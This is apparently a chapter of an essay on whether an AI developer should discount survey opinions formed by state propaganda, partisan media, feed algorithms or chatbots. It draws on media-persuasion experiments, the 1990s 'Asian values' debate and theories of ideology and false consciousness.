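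Broockman and Kalla randomly chose about 40 per cent of the Fox News viewers in their study and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN between 31 August and 25 September 2020, shortly before the presidential election between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. To get the money, viewers had to answer quiz questions about the programmes. They watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*).

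That month, CNN focused on the severity of the COVID-19 pandemic and Trump's handling of it, and was sympathetic to voting by post. Fox focused on racial protests, warned that postal voting would increase the risk of fraud, and told viewers almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than elsewhere.

By the end of the four weeks, the paid viewers differed from the unpaid ones in several ways:

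- They were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and more likely to support voting by post.
- They were less likely to believe that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot more police officers if Biden won.
- They were more likely to think that Trump's campaign was taking few precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies.
- They gave more importance to the pandemic, compared with the harm done by the protests.
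- They were more likely to doubt that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad.

They also rated Trump slightly lower, by three points on a "feeling thermometer", but remained firmly conservative. Their trust in Biden and their opinion of CNN did not rise, their attitudes to policing, race and climate change hardly changed, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted. As in Beijing, the evidence that beliefs changed is much stronger than the evidence that values did.

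The experiment supports premise 2, because some of these beliefs evidently depended on what Fox had left out. It doesn't show that Fox viewers are more misled than CNN viewers. Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that both networks filtered the news to suit their side. CNN gave much less coverage than Fox to Trump's success in getting Israel, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates to normalise relations. Nobody paid CNN viewers to watch Fox, so we don't know how far their beliefs would have moved. The participants had also agreed to watch another channel for money, and more stubborn viewers may have changed their beliefs less.

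Two months later, the paid viewers had mostly gone back to Fox, and their opinions had reverted. A developer who asked them whether an AI assistant should warn users about postal voting might have got different answers in late September and late November.

The Beijing and Fox results both fit the explanation that people's beliefs about current events follow their current sources of news. The Beijing students' new opinions lasted, but Chen and Yang surveyed them while they still had access to the foreign press, and many were still reading it. The Fox viewers, whose new opinions did not last, had stopped watching CNN. The difference therefore does not show that Fox had a firmer hold on its viewers than censorship had on the students.

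Most Americans get less of their news from one side than these viewers did. *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption* (Broockman and Kalla 2025) found that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Relatively few viewers who share a channel's politics also watch channels from the other side. So cable news alone makes premise 2 true of a sizeable minority of Americans. The objection would be stronger if other commercial media had similar effects on the rest.

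### State messages that face competition

The experiments with Fox viewers and Beijing students weakened a slanted source's influence on people. Other researchers have done the reverse by showing a government's messages to people it does not control. If state media persuade mainly because they have no rivals, these messages should be much less persuasive when people also hear the other side.

In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 6,276 people in 19 countries to watch two short videos, then asked whether they would rather have a Chinese or an American political system in their own country. The table's figures come from *Can China Sell the "China Model" to a Global Audience?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre on China's economy. The last two percentages are calculated from the changes it reports.

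| Videos | Preferred China's political model |
|---|---|
| Two about nature | 16% |
| Two from the Chinese government | 54% |
| Two from the American government | About 8% |
| One from each government | About 22% |

There is some reason to be cautious about the jump from 16 to 54 per cent, which is very large for two videos. The same summary calls it a 41 per cent increase, which doesn't match. The abstract of the published article reports only that the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Participants answered immediately after watching, so nobody knows how many still held the new preference a week later.

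Mattingly and colleagues conclude that the American messages were less persuasive. They clearly shifted opinion by fewer percentage points, but they also had far fewer people left to persuade. The American videos won over about half of the 16 per cent who would otherwise have preferred China's model. The Chinese videos won over 38 of the other 84 percentage points, or about 45 per cent. By the persuasion rate that Chen and Yang use, the two governments did about equally well.

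The most important result here is for the mixed group, who saw one video from each side. Their support for China's model rose by only six points, compared with 38 among people who saw two Chinese videos. Some of that difference must come from watching one fewer Chinese video, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it. A government's message probably loses much of its effect when people hear a reply immediately, and the pupil has never heard a reply.

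People in open societies can also ignore foreign state media, and most do. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, cite an earlier finding that China's international channel is most persuasive to the viewers least likely to choose it. They built a copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Chinese state media made participants like China less, but entertaining videos by pro-China influencers, who earn perhaps $400 to $800 a month from them, made participants like China more.

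Those influencers belong partly to each half of the symmetry objection, since they spread a government's message to make money. The Taiwanese newspaper group *The China Times* is a more serious case. Its owner has large business interests in mainland China, and former employees and others say that it takes editorial instructions from Beijing. For *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, Kao (2026) paid people to read the group's political news for two weeks before Taiwan's January 2020 election. Of those who had not planned to vote for the candidate Beijing favoured, 15.9 per cent moved towards him. The effect came mostly from people with no party and people already friendly to China, while some sceptics became more hostile to China.

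The candidate lost heavily. A Taiwanese voter who liked him after reading *The China Times* had still lived through a free campaign in which rival papers attacked him every day. It would be strange to discount her view merely because a foreign government had helped produce one of her newspapers.

### Feeds that an algorithm arranges

Many people now get their news from social media, where software decides which posts they see first. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' usual feeds with a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes. Other studies of Meta's platforms also found no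 effect, although many users saw mostly posts from people who agreed with them.

This looks like good evidence against premise 2, at least for those platforms. But switching off an influence may not undo its effects. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They paid almost 5,000 American users to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks, which meant that some had to switch the algorithm on and others had to switch it off.

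Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started with the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who kept the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on political attitudes.

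Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain this. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists, especially conservative ones, and fewer from news organisations. Some users began to follow the activists, and those who did would still see their posts after turning the algorithm off. The study can't rule out another possible explanation, that the minority who had chosen the chronological feed were just easier to influence.

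If the explanation is right, the Meta experiments could have missed an earlier effect, and commercial influence can outlast its source, as the effects of schooling do. A user may not remember that an algorithm introduced her to an activist she follows, and may suppose that she simply found someone sensible, much as the cinema-goer thinks he just likes ice cream.

However, the effects on X were fairly small and seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents. They also depend on the platform and its owner, so other feeds may shift people's views in a different direction or not at all.

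### Chatbots that persuade

An AI developer that asks the public for opinions may already have influenced those opinions, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive these systems can be when told to persuade. People in Britain gave their opinion of a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and gave their opinion again.

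The AI systems were more persuasive than any of the humans. They moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI systems, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans. The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems supplied. When the researchers limited them to short messages at human speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

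False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. Like viewers of state television, they were weighing reasons they could not check, so this kind of influence need not bypass anyone's reasoning.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, and among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is still notable for one conversation, and people who use an assistant every day have many. But an ordinary assistant mostly answers questions and doesn't try to change anyone's mind, so we can't infer from these figures how much influence it has.

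The evidence about ordinary use of AI is weaker. In the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI, 44.5 per cent of respondents said they felt surer of their beliefs after using it. Some may have checked a belief and found it was true, while others may have used an assistant that agreed with them too readily. People can also feel surer without changing their minds, and they are not very good at judging what has influenced them.

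A developer that discounts views because a powerful organisation shaped them must also consider its own influence. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Suppose a company's assistant gives weak answers when users ask about making AI companies pay for harm they cause. If the company then surveys its users on that question, it has the same conflict of interest as a government that surveys its citizens about criticism of the government.

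### A Beijing student and a Fox viewer

The evidence supports a modest version of premise 2. Commercial media form some sincere views by selecting what people hear, though the effects are often small or short-lived. Anyone who would treat views formed in closed societies differently has to identify a relevant difference. The table compares a student in Chen and Yang's experiment with a viewer in Broockman and Kalla's.

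| | Beijing student | Fox News viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | The government controls domestic news and blocks many foreign sites | Fox is one of several networks, and they contradict each other |
| Punishment for dissent | The state can punish people who publish criticism | The state does not punish it, though friends may disapprove |
| Access to rivals | Needs special software, which was cheap and widely tolerated at the time | Needs only a remote control |
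| Source's aims | To keep public support for the government, among others | To make money, and to help one political side |
| Ease of correction | Paid reading changed beliefs, and many students kept reading | Paid viewing changed beliefs, and most viewers went back to Fox |

The Fox viewer and the student differ only in degree in their access to rival news, even though this looks like the plainest difference between them. Both could have found the other side's news without much trouble, and neither usually bothered. The difference is larger for a poor farmer who has never heard of circumvention software, or for anyone in a country where the police look for it. What other people know also matters. If the Fox viewer never watches CNN, her sister may still tell her what it reported, whereas the student's friends have mostly read the same censored news.

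If a government and a cable company broadcast the same misleading programme, their audiences have equally poor evidence, whatever each broadcaster hoped to gain. Government propaganda and commercial media also use some of the same methods. Mattingly and Yao (2022), in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, tested real Chinese propaganda, including clips from television dramas, on more than 6,800 people in China, and argue that its emotional appeal makes it effective. The source's aims matter, however, when it has a stake in the survey question, as a government has in the item about criticism. Commercial media have a similar stake in whether assistants should carry advertisements.

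Present evidence also doesn't show that opinions formed by propaganda are easier or harder to correct than those formed by commercial media, because the experiments lasted for different lengths of time, used different questions and measured persistence differently.

Monopoly matters more, because rival sources partly cancel each other out. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 Americans, conservative channels have led 60 people to agree with an item and liberal channels have led 50 to disagree, so the total is off by ten. A government that changed 60 answers and silenced its critics would put the total off by 60. Individual Americans may be just as misled, but the survey total is less distorted. This defence of commercial media fails wherever the outlets all lean the same way, as Herman and Chomsky thought they did on many subjects. Monopoly is therefore also a matter of degree, although a dominant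 newspaper is still very far from a state that runs every newspaper.

Punishment is the best candidate for a difference in kind between state propaganda and commercial media. Fox can mislead people who disagree with it, but it can't imprison them. A government that imprisons its critics also wrongs the student, who never gets to hear them, and the Fox viewer isn't wronged in this way.

A government that punishes its critics does wrong, but the student living under it does not, and she gains nothing from the punishment. Her view may rest on evidence no worse than the Fox viewer's. Punishing critics makes a bad argument more likely to go unanswered, but how much more likely depends on how often the government punishes people and how many critics keep talking anyway. The student and the Fox viewer may therefore differ only in how likely they are to hear a bad argument answered, even though only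 her government punishes critics.

### Discounting both, neither, or by degree

A developer could consistently accept that the standard condemns commercially formed opinion and discount both groups, which some critics of advertising might welcome. But if it gave every respondent half a vote, all the percentages would stay the same. Discounting changes the result only if some people lose more weight than others, so the developer would have to judge how much weight Fox viewers, CNN viewers and people who get their news from an algorithm should each lose. The people making that judgment also follow the news, which may have shaped their own views in the same way.

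An AI developer could instead accept the objection's conclusion and discount neither set of views. Democracies usually do the same with their voters. They regulate the people who exert influence, for example by limiting who owns television stations or requiring advertisers to identify themselves, but they don't discount the audience's votes. A developer can't pass a media law for a closed society, but it can avoid adding to the damage by making its own assistant accurate.

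The weakness of this response is that tolerating one distortion is a poor reason to tolerate a much bigger one. The symmetry objection shows that a standard based on selective information also applies to opinion in democracies, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a government with a monopoly can change hundreds of answers in the same direction. Someone who discounts neither group's views needs another reply, such as an appeal to equal standing or a human rights floor.

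The remaining option is to apply one graded standard to everyone. The developer would ask how far a single source controls what a person hears about the question, whether others can safely contradict that source, and whether the source has a stake in the answer. Nationality would not matter in itself. The views of someone in a closed society who follows the foreign press might keep their full weight. Those of an American who hears about a subject from only one channel might count for a little less, and those of a pupil schooled in the closed society might count for less still.

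This answers the symmetry objection directly because it treats like cases alike, but it is also the hardest option to carry out. People who can safely describe their media habits often don't know how much they watch. Even accurate answers would measure exposure, which is a poor guide to influence. *The China Times* swayed undecided readers and sometimes repelled sceptics, and on X the same algorithm seems to have left Democrats' views largely unchanged. Two people with identical media habits could therefore deserve quite different weights under this standard, but a developer looking at their habits would give them the same weight.

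The grades might be more useful before the survey than after it. If a question scores badly for many respondents because they hear about it mostly from one source with a stake in the answer, the developer could give all participants a short account of the main arguments on each side before they answer. The Fox viewer, the CNN viewer and the student would get the same account, and the developer would count their answers equally. Someone would still have to write the account fairly, and the developer might have to pay people to read it.

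## Whether a view belongs to a culture or to its government

If a developer discounts a view as shaped by propaganda, an official from the country concerned may reply that the view is part of the national culture. If the official is right, the developer is discounting part of a people's way of life. But a developer who accepts the claim when it is false lets the government speak for its citizens.

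Asian governments and their critics argued about this in the 1990s, in a dispute over "Asian values". The dispute is a useful test case because both sides claimed to speak for the same people and some of the countries have since changed their system of government.

### What the officials claimed

In spring 1993, 34 Asian and Pacific governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a United Nations conference on human rights, and issued the *Bangkok Declaration* (World Conference on Human Rights, 1993). They accepted that human rights are universal, but wanted "national and regional particularities" taken into account and objected to interference in countries' internal affairs. The declaration doesn't mention putting family or community first, and it gives equal emphasis to all categories of rights, though people often treat it as the founding text of Asian values.

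Some delegates went further in their speeches. *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings* (Walsh, 1993) records that Malaysia wanted a balance between individual and community rights. The leader of Indonesia's delegation argued that political rights depend on development. He asked how illiterate people could express opinions freely, or how unemployed people could exercise their right to join a union.

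Lee Kuan Yew, who had been prime minister of Singapore for three decades, gave the best-known version of the argument in a 1994 interview with the journalist Fareed Zakaria in *Foreign Affairs*. He said that Eastern societies "believe that the individual exists in the context of his family", and that their governments leave to the family what it does best. He thought Americans had expanded individual rights at the expense of order, while people in the East wanted a well-ordered society first, so that everyone could enjoy their freedom. Lee was not "intellectually convinced" that one man, one vote was the best system. He suggested giving two votes to men over forty with families. This is much like Mill's scheme, but it gives the extra vote for parenthood rather than education.

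The claim that people in Singapore put family and order first is about their values. It needs different evidence from the claim that a poor country develops faster without elections, which is about economics and may have nothing to do with culture. Even if both are true, they don't show which government people want, because someone can honour their parents, dislike disorder and still want to vote ministers out.

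### Asian replies

Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean opposition leader whom a military court had sentenced to death, answered Lee in the same magazine. In *Is Culture Destiny?*, Kim (1994) denied that Asian governments leave families alone. South Korea required households to attend monthly neighbourhood meetings to hear government directives, and Singapore regulated even chewing gum. He also argued that industrialisation was making Asian societies more individualistic, and that Singapore had never given democracy a fair chance.

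Kim found democratic ideas in Asian traditions too. The Chinese philosopher Mencius held that people could overthrow a king who governed badly, and Confucian scholars learned that they had a duty to rebuke a ruler who went wrong. These examples are good evidence that holding rulers to account is not foreign to Asia. They don't amount to democracy, since Mencius did not propose that the people elect the next king, and Kim grants that Europeans developed electoral democracy first.

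Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, made a broader version of this argument. Asia has well over half of the world's people, and Sen doubted that they share any values that set them apart from everyone else. The Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar defended religious tolerance, and Confucius advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offended him. Asian and Western traditions both include authoritarian writers, such as Plato in the West. In an article published by Rediff the following year, Sen wrote that both traditions contain supporters and critics of the ideas behind human rights.

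Sen also looked at who was making the claim, and often it was officials. *Human Rights and Asian Values* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". People who benefit from a claim may still be right, but their testimony is weak evidence if nobody can safely contradict them. If a factory owner sacks anyone who joins a union, we learn little about his workers' views from his report that they dislike unions.

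Some Asians contradicted their governments in Bangkok. Just before the official meeting, about 240 people from 110 non-governmental organisations in Asia and the Pacific gathered there and wrote their own declaration, which Walsh reprints. They said that universal human rights standards "are rooted in many cultures" and that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate those rights. They rejected trading one set of rights for another. They also complained that several countries had no independent media and that school curricula tended to favour the ruling elites.

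Yet these groups did more than repeat what Western governments said. They blamed imperialism for much of the region's poverty, defended collective rights, and wrote that enjoying human rights "implies a degree of social responsibility to the community". Both sides in Bangkok therefore thought that people have duties to their communities, but they disagreed about whether those duties include deferring to the state.

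The replies show that Asians disagreed with one another, but they don't show how many were on each side. Nobody had elected the activists, and people who join human rights groups are not a random sample of the public.

### Bell's more sympathetic reading

The political philosopher Daniel Bell, who has taught in Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China, thinks critics were too quick to dismiss the debate because dictators had joined it. In *East Meets West* (2000), he criticises governments that use culture as an excuse for repression, but he takes seriously other East Asian critics of Western liberalism, who may know more than outsiders about which rights to protect first when their country can't protect them all. Bell also thinks activists will persuade more people if they argue for human rights from local traditions.

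He allows that some differences in values may justify different laws. One of his examples is the duty to care for elderly parents. A 1995 Singapore law lets parents who can't support themselves claim maintenance from their adult children. Someone might reasonably prefer a state pension, but the duty behind the law is much older than Singapore's government and does not protect ministers from criticism.

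A similar difference could matter for an AI system. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should take a job abroad when her father is ill and lives alone. Respondents in Singapore might want the assistant to give more weight to her father's needs than respondents in Denmark would. A developer who dismissed that preference because Singapore's leaders also praise the family would make the mistake Bell describes.

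Bell is more controversial when he defends political meritocracy, in which examinations and past performance help select leaders. People can sincerely favour such a system, but somebody has to judge merit, and the current rulers have an obvious interest in doing it themselves.

### South Korea and Taiwan after authoritarian rule

South Korea and Taiwan both had authoritarian governments and strong Confucian traditions, and both became democracies.

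Army officers dominated South Korea's government for most of the period from 1961 to 1987. In June 1987 huge protests forced the government to accept direct presidential elections. A former general won the first after two opposition leaders split the vote, but a civilian won the next, and Kim Dae-jung became president in 1998. When a later president declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament voted it down within hours while crowds protested outside.

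The Kuomintang party ruled Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987, and its schools taught Confucian morality. Its opponents founded a party in 1986, when this was still illegal, and the government chose not to suppress it. Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996, and the opposition won the second in 2000.

This is strong evidence against the claim that democracy cannot work in societies like these. The protests in Seoul are especially useful because they happened before the change of government. By 1987, many South Koreans were already demanding elections while the old government still controlled the news. Their preference therefore differs from those in Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution, where a new system taught people new preferences.

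The evidence against putting development first is much weaker. Both economies grew quickly under authoritarian rule and became democratic afterwards, which is roughly the order that Indonesia's delegate recommended. Their history does not show whether they could have grown as fast with elections. But development doesn't reliably bring democracy. Singapore is richer than both, and the same party has governed it since 1959.

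In *Authoritarian Nostalgia in Asia* (2007), Chang, Chu and Park reported that many citizens of the region's newer democracies, including South Korea and Taiwan, were only weakly committed to democracy. Some of this weak commitment was probably disappointment with particular governments.

### What surveys found

Russell Dalton and Nhu-Ngoc Ong tested the thesis in *Authority Orientations and Democratic Attitudes* (2005). They used the World Values Survey to compare several East Asian societies, including China, Japan and South Korea, with Western democracies around the Pacific. East Asians were not consistently more deferential to authority than Westerners, and deference had little to do with whether people supported democracy. Very few Japanese respondents to the survey have said that greater respect for authority would be a good thing, whereas most Americans have.

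In *The Asian Values Thesis Revisited* (2011), Christian Welzel used the same survey to study what he calls emancipative values, roughly the desire for people to have free choice and equal opportunities. He found that these values tend to strengthen with education and development in Asia, much as they do elsewhere. This suggests that part of the difference between East and West came from differences in development, as Kim had argued.

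Both studies depend on what people say about broad ideas, which is a problem in a closed society. Respondents may hide their opinions, or the government may have taught them its own meaning of "democracy", as China seems to have done through its new textbooks. A student who says she supports democracy may therefore be endorsing her current government.

### Trading elections for income

A more recent experiment avoids some of these difficulties because the researchers never asked people whether they support democracy. For *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (2026), Adsera, Arenas and Boix surveyed people online in eight countries in spring 2025, with about 2,000 respondents in most countries, 1,200 in Argentina and 800 in Singapore.

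Each respondent saw eight pairs of imaginary societies and chose one from each pair. The societies varied at random in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, safety at night, public health care, whether effort or connections helped people get ahead, and whether the national government was freely elected. Adsera and colleagues compared thousands of choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

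The table shows how much free elections increased the chance that people would choose a society, and how much extra monthly income the median respondent would need to make up for losing them. The last column gives the feature that best predicted people's choices.

| Country | Effect of free elections, in percentage points | Income needed to give up elections, as a share of the national average | Best predictor |
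|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 49 | 170% | Elections |
| United States | About 25 | 119% | Elections |
| Mexico | About 25 | 90% | Own income |
| South Africa | About 25 | 80% | Own income |
| Philippines | 19 | 67% | Own income |
| Singapore | 15 | 41% | Safety |
| India (urban) | 10 | 46% | Own income |
| China (urban) | 9 | 27% | Own income |

At the average incomes the experiment used, the median Chinese respondent would give up elections for about 1,350 yuan a month, and the median American for about $7,100. Elsewhere Adsera and colleagues put the American figure at about twice the average income, so the ranking of the countries is more reliable than the exact amounts. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

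Some of the results favor Lee's view. Singaporeans cared more about safety than people anywhere else did, and respondents in the Asian countries generally valued elections less than respondents elsewhere did. But even in China, the average respondent preferred a society with free elections to an otherwise identical one without them. The results support the claim that many people there rank income and safety above elections, but not that they place no value on elections.

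The design also helps to separate values from beliefs. People might oppose elections because they expect them to make the streets dangerous or the country poor. Respondents in this experiment knew how safe and rich each society was, so those fears should have affected their choices less. The low value that Chinese respondents gave to elections is therefore harder to explain as a mistake about how elections affect crime or income. They might still have expected other problems, such as bitter divisions between parties.

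The Indian result makes it difficult to explain the Chinese result by censorship. Urban Indians valued elections only slightly more than urban Chinese did, even though Indians have voted in competitive elections for most of the time since independence and their press is much freer than China's. Confucian culture does not explain the Indian result either. Perhaps Indians take elections for granted or have lost patience with the politicians they elect, while the Chinese result has a different cause.

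Adsera and colleagues found that the country respondents lived in accounted for over half of the explained differences in how much they valued elections, compared with less than a third for income and safety. But "country" covers culture, history, schooling, censorship and people's experience of their own government, and Adsera and colleagues say they did not design the study to find out where the values come from. They also found that, within the same country, people who thought their fellow citizens were not ready for democracy valued elections less. A government might well teach that belief, but a person could also reach it after watching a badly run election.

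It would be useful to run the same experiment in Taiwan, which shares a language and many traditions with mainland China but has had free elections and a free press for decades. If Taiwanese respondents cared about elections as much as Americans did, it would be harder to attribute the low Chinese figure to Chinese culture. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the two societies had very different histories long before Taiwan became a democracy.

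### Signs that a value is more than official doctrine

The debate suggests some signs that a value belongs to the people who hold it and does not merely repeat what their government says:

- The value is older than the regime.
- The regime's opponents hold it too.
- It survives when people emigrate or the regime falls.
- People can dispute it openly, and many still hold it.

The easiest sign to check is a view's age. Belief in duties to parents is far older than any present Asian government, but the Confucian case for Singapore's political system is fairly new. According to The New York Review of Books, Lee Kuan Yew said in 1967 that he was no more Chinese than President Kennedy was Irish. In the 1980s his government brought in scholars from abroad to help design a school course in Confucian ethics, but more pupils chose to study Buddhism than Confucian ethics.

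But an old value may just be the doctrine of an earlier government. Kim praises the examinations that selected officials in China and Korea for centuries, yet candidates had to master texts the state prescribed. New values can also be people's own. Until fairly recently, hardly anyone thought women should vote, but a woman who thinks so today is not repeating propaganda.

If a regime's opponents share one of its values, they probably don't hold it out of loyalty to the regime. The activists in Bangkok endorsed responsibility to the community, so a developer has some reason to think that this value is held by more than the officials who praised it. However, dissidents often went to the same schools as everyone else, and they may have absorbed official teaching about, say, a neighbouring country without noticing. A small group of dissidents may also reject something that most of their compatriots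 sincerely value, such as a religious tradition, so their rejection doesn't show that only the government values it.

Emigration removes people from their government's schools and broadcasters. Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal found that immigrants in Europe tend to hold the views on redistribution common in their birth countries, and that the pattern partly persists among their children. This suggests that parents pass on values without a government's help. But refugees may have left because they rejected the official values, while other emigrants still watch their home country's state television. Emigrants who lose a value may have examined and rejected it, or may just have adjusted to their new neighbours.

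A change of regime also affects people who stay, so studying one avoids the problem of who chooses to leave. But values can outlast a regime because it taught them thoroughly, as with the Germans who grew up under the Nazis, and East German attitudes to the welfare state are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Values that nobody imposed can also fade. In 1998 about 90 per cent of South Koreans told the national statistics office that families should look after elderly parents. Twenty years later fewer than 30 per cent did, and most of the others wanted the government or society to share the responsibility. The likely reasons are that cities had grown, families had become smaller and the state had begun to pay pensions, not that the older belief had been propaganda.

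Open dispute is perhaps the best sign that a view belongs to a culture, because people who still hold it after hearing its critics have had a chance to reject it. Closed societies lack open dispute about their governments, so we can learn very little from silence there. Even in an open society, a view may go undisputed because nearly everyone shares it, as with burying the dead respectfully.

The table applies these signs to two values that Asian officials defended.

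| Sign | Adult children should support their parents | Newspapers should defer to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Older than the regime | Yes | Partly, though the duty to rebuke bad rulers is old too |
| Shared by opponents | Probably by many | No, since the activists in Bangkok demanded free expression |
| Survives emigration | Probably to some extent | Hard to tell, because critics have more reason to leave |
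| Survives a change of regime | Faded in South Korea, for reasons that seem mostly economic | Not as official policy in South Korea or Taiwan |
| Open to dispute | Yes | Often not, because governments punish critics |

The first value looks much more like part of a culture than the second does, though neither gets a perfect score. The survey item about criticising the government resembles the second value. The item about valuing social harmony above open debate has elements of both.

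A developer could use these signs to check an official's claim that "our people" hold a value. The signs are much less useful for judging one respondent's answer. A Singaporean who thinks children should support their parents may have learned this from her grandmother, a school textbook or both, and she may not remember which came first. If her neighbour disagrees, he is no less a part of their culture, and the value being traditional gives him no reason to accept it.

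## Who may say that another person's view is not really her own

An official may say that his people defer to their leaders by tradition, and a foreigner may reply that they defer only because of propaganda. Both are speaking for those people. A woman who ticked "agree" on a survey question about deferring to leaders might resent both, because neither has asked her.

Marxists have long made a claim like the foreigner's. They say that people can have a false consciousness, which means that their beliefs serve those who dominate them and keep them from seeing their own interests.

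### Engels's thinker and Lukacs's workers

The phrase "false consciousness" comes from Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator. In *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter of July 1893, he used it to describe "the so-called thinker", not deceived workers. Such a thinker supposes that his ideas come from earlier ideas and doesn't know what really moves him. He might believe that Adam Smith defeated earlier economists simply by having better arguments, whereas Engels thought changes in the economy lay behind Smith's success. Otherwise, Engels joked, Richard the Lionheart could have introduced free trade instead of going on crusade, and spared everyone five hundred years of misery. By this standard, the people who design an AI survey are at least as likely to suffer from false consciousness as the people who answer it.

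In *Class Consciousness*, the Hungarian philosopher Lukacs (1920) distinguished what workers actually think from what they would think if they could grasp their situation and the interests that arise from it. He "imputed" the latter thoughts to the class as a whole. They are "neither the sum nor the average" of what its members think, so a survey of every worker might not reveal them.

The consciousness that Lukacs imputes to a class sounds like an informed preference, but it belongs to a position in the economy rather than to a person. If a developer predicts that the viewer would change his answer once he knew about the flood, the viewer can prove the developer wrong by learning about it and keeping his answer, whereas no single worker can prove Lukacs wrong this way. Lukacs accepted that a false consciousness can be an understandable response to someone's situation, and he thought the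 capitalist class had one too. But somebody has to say what the imputed thoughts are, and elsewhere in the same book he made the Communist Party their bearer. A ruling party can use this idea against its critics, so the diagnosis of false consciousness is as available to censors as to their opponents.

### What is wrong with an ideological belief

The philosopher Raymond Geuss asked what people are objecting to when they call a belief ideological. Eagleton (1994), in *Ideology*, summarises his answer, which separates three possible faults:

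- **Epistemic:** the belief is untrue.
- **Functional:** it helps to keep an unjust power in place, even if it is true.
- **Genetic:** it springs from a discreditable political motive that the believer doesn't know about.

A belief can have one of these faults without the others. Suppose the woman agrees with the survey item because she thinks that criticism leads to protests and that soldiers would fire on the protesters. If she is right, her belief is true and well founded, yet it helps the government survive. A developer who discounted it for that reason would be giving less weight to an accurate view.

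A bad origin doesn't make a belief false either. In *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, Rosen imagines a society whose members correctly believe that the earth goes round the sun, but only because they identify the sun with their ruler and the earth with his subjects. He thinks origins are still relevant when neither logic nor evidence settles a question. Someone whose only reason for a belief is that it cheers him up should distrust it. By the same reasoning, if the pupil finds that her only reason for distrusting critics is that her teachers punished doubt, she should reconsider. A stranger would find it harder to know that she has no other reason.

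### Whether societies produce the beliefs they need

Rosen mainly criticizes a more ambitious theory, according to which false consciousness exists *because* it sustains an unjust society. On this theory, rulers need not trick anyone, since the society itself somehow produces the beliefs that sustain it. We can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves, since natural selection explains how that benefit could lead to long necks. Rosen finds no similar mechanism for societies, and no good evidence that they generally produce the beliefs that would preserve them.

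A false belief can benefit rulers even when that benefit doesn't explain why people hold it. In an essay that Eagleton reprints, Elster takes an example from Veyne about dependent men in classical antiquity. Such a man could see that he owed his food and safety to his master and would be worse off if his master disappeared. From this he wrongly concluded that a society without masters would be intolerable. The mistake benefited the masters, but it came from his own limited view of society.

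The mechanism is more obvious in a closed society, where officials write the textbooks and censor the news, so Rosen's doubt about the theory of ideology doesn't extend to propaganda. But he also asks why people who lose from an arrangement would accept what its beneficiaries teach them, and that question does apply to propaganda. Kogelmann, in *The demand and supply of false consciousness*, argues that control of schools, churches and news agencies is not enough to explain this acceptance, and explores the idea that the oppressed benefit from believing. For example, a clerk who sincerely admires the government doesn't have to pretend at work. The study of China's new textbooks suggests that official teaching does have some effect of its own, though it can't show why students accepted it.

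Obedience is also poor evidence of belief. Rosen compares an oppressed population to hostages held by a lone gunman. They all know that together they could overpower him, but they can't coordinate. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, reply to a similar argument that ideology may prevent people from considering revolt at all, because they think the existing order is natural. Each explanation could be true of different people in the same country. A survey they could answer safely would help to tell them apart, since people who obey only because they can't coordinate would disagree with an item endorsing the existing order, while those who think it natural would be more likely to agree.

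### What psychologists have found

In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair, even when those arrangements harm them. They called this "system justification". Researchers often measure it by asking people whether their society is fair and whether people in it usually get what they deserve.

One early study asked a question similar to our survey item. In 2003 Jost and colleagues reported that low-income Americans and African Americans were more likely than others to support limits on the right of citizens and the media to criticise the government. This fits the theory, but there are other possible explanations. For instance, people with less schooling tend to be less tolerant of political criticism, and poorer people have on average had less schooling.

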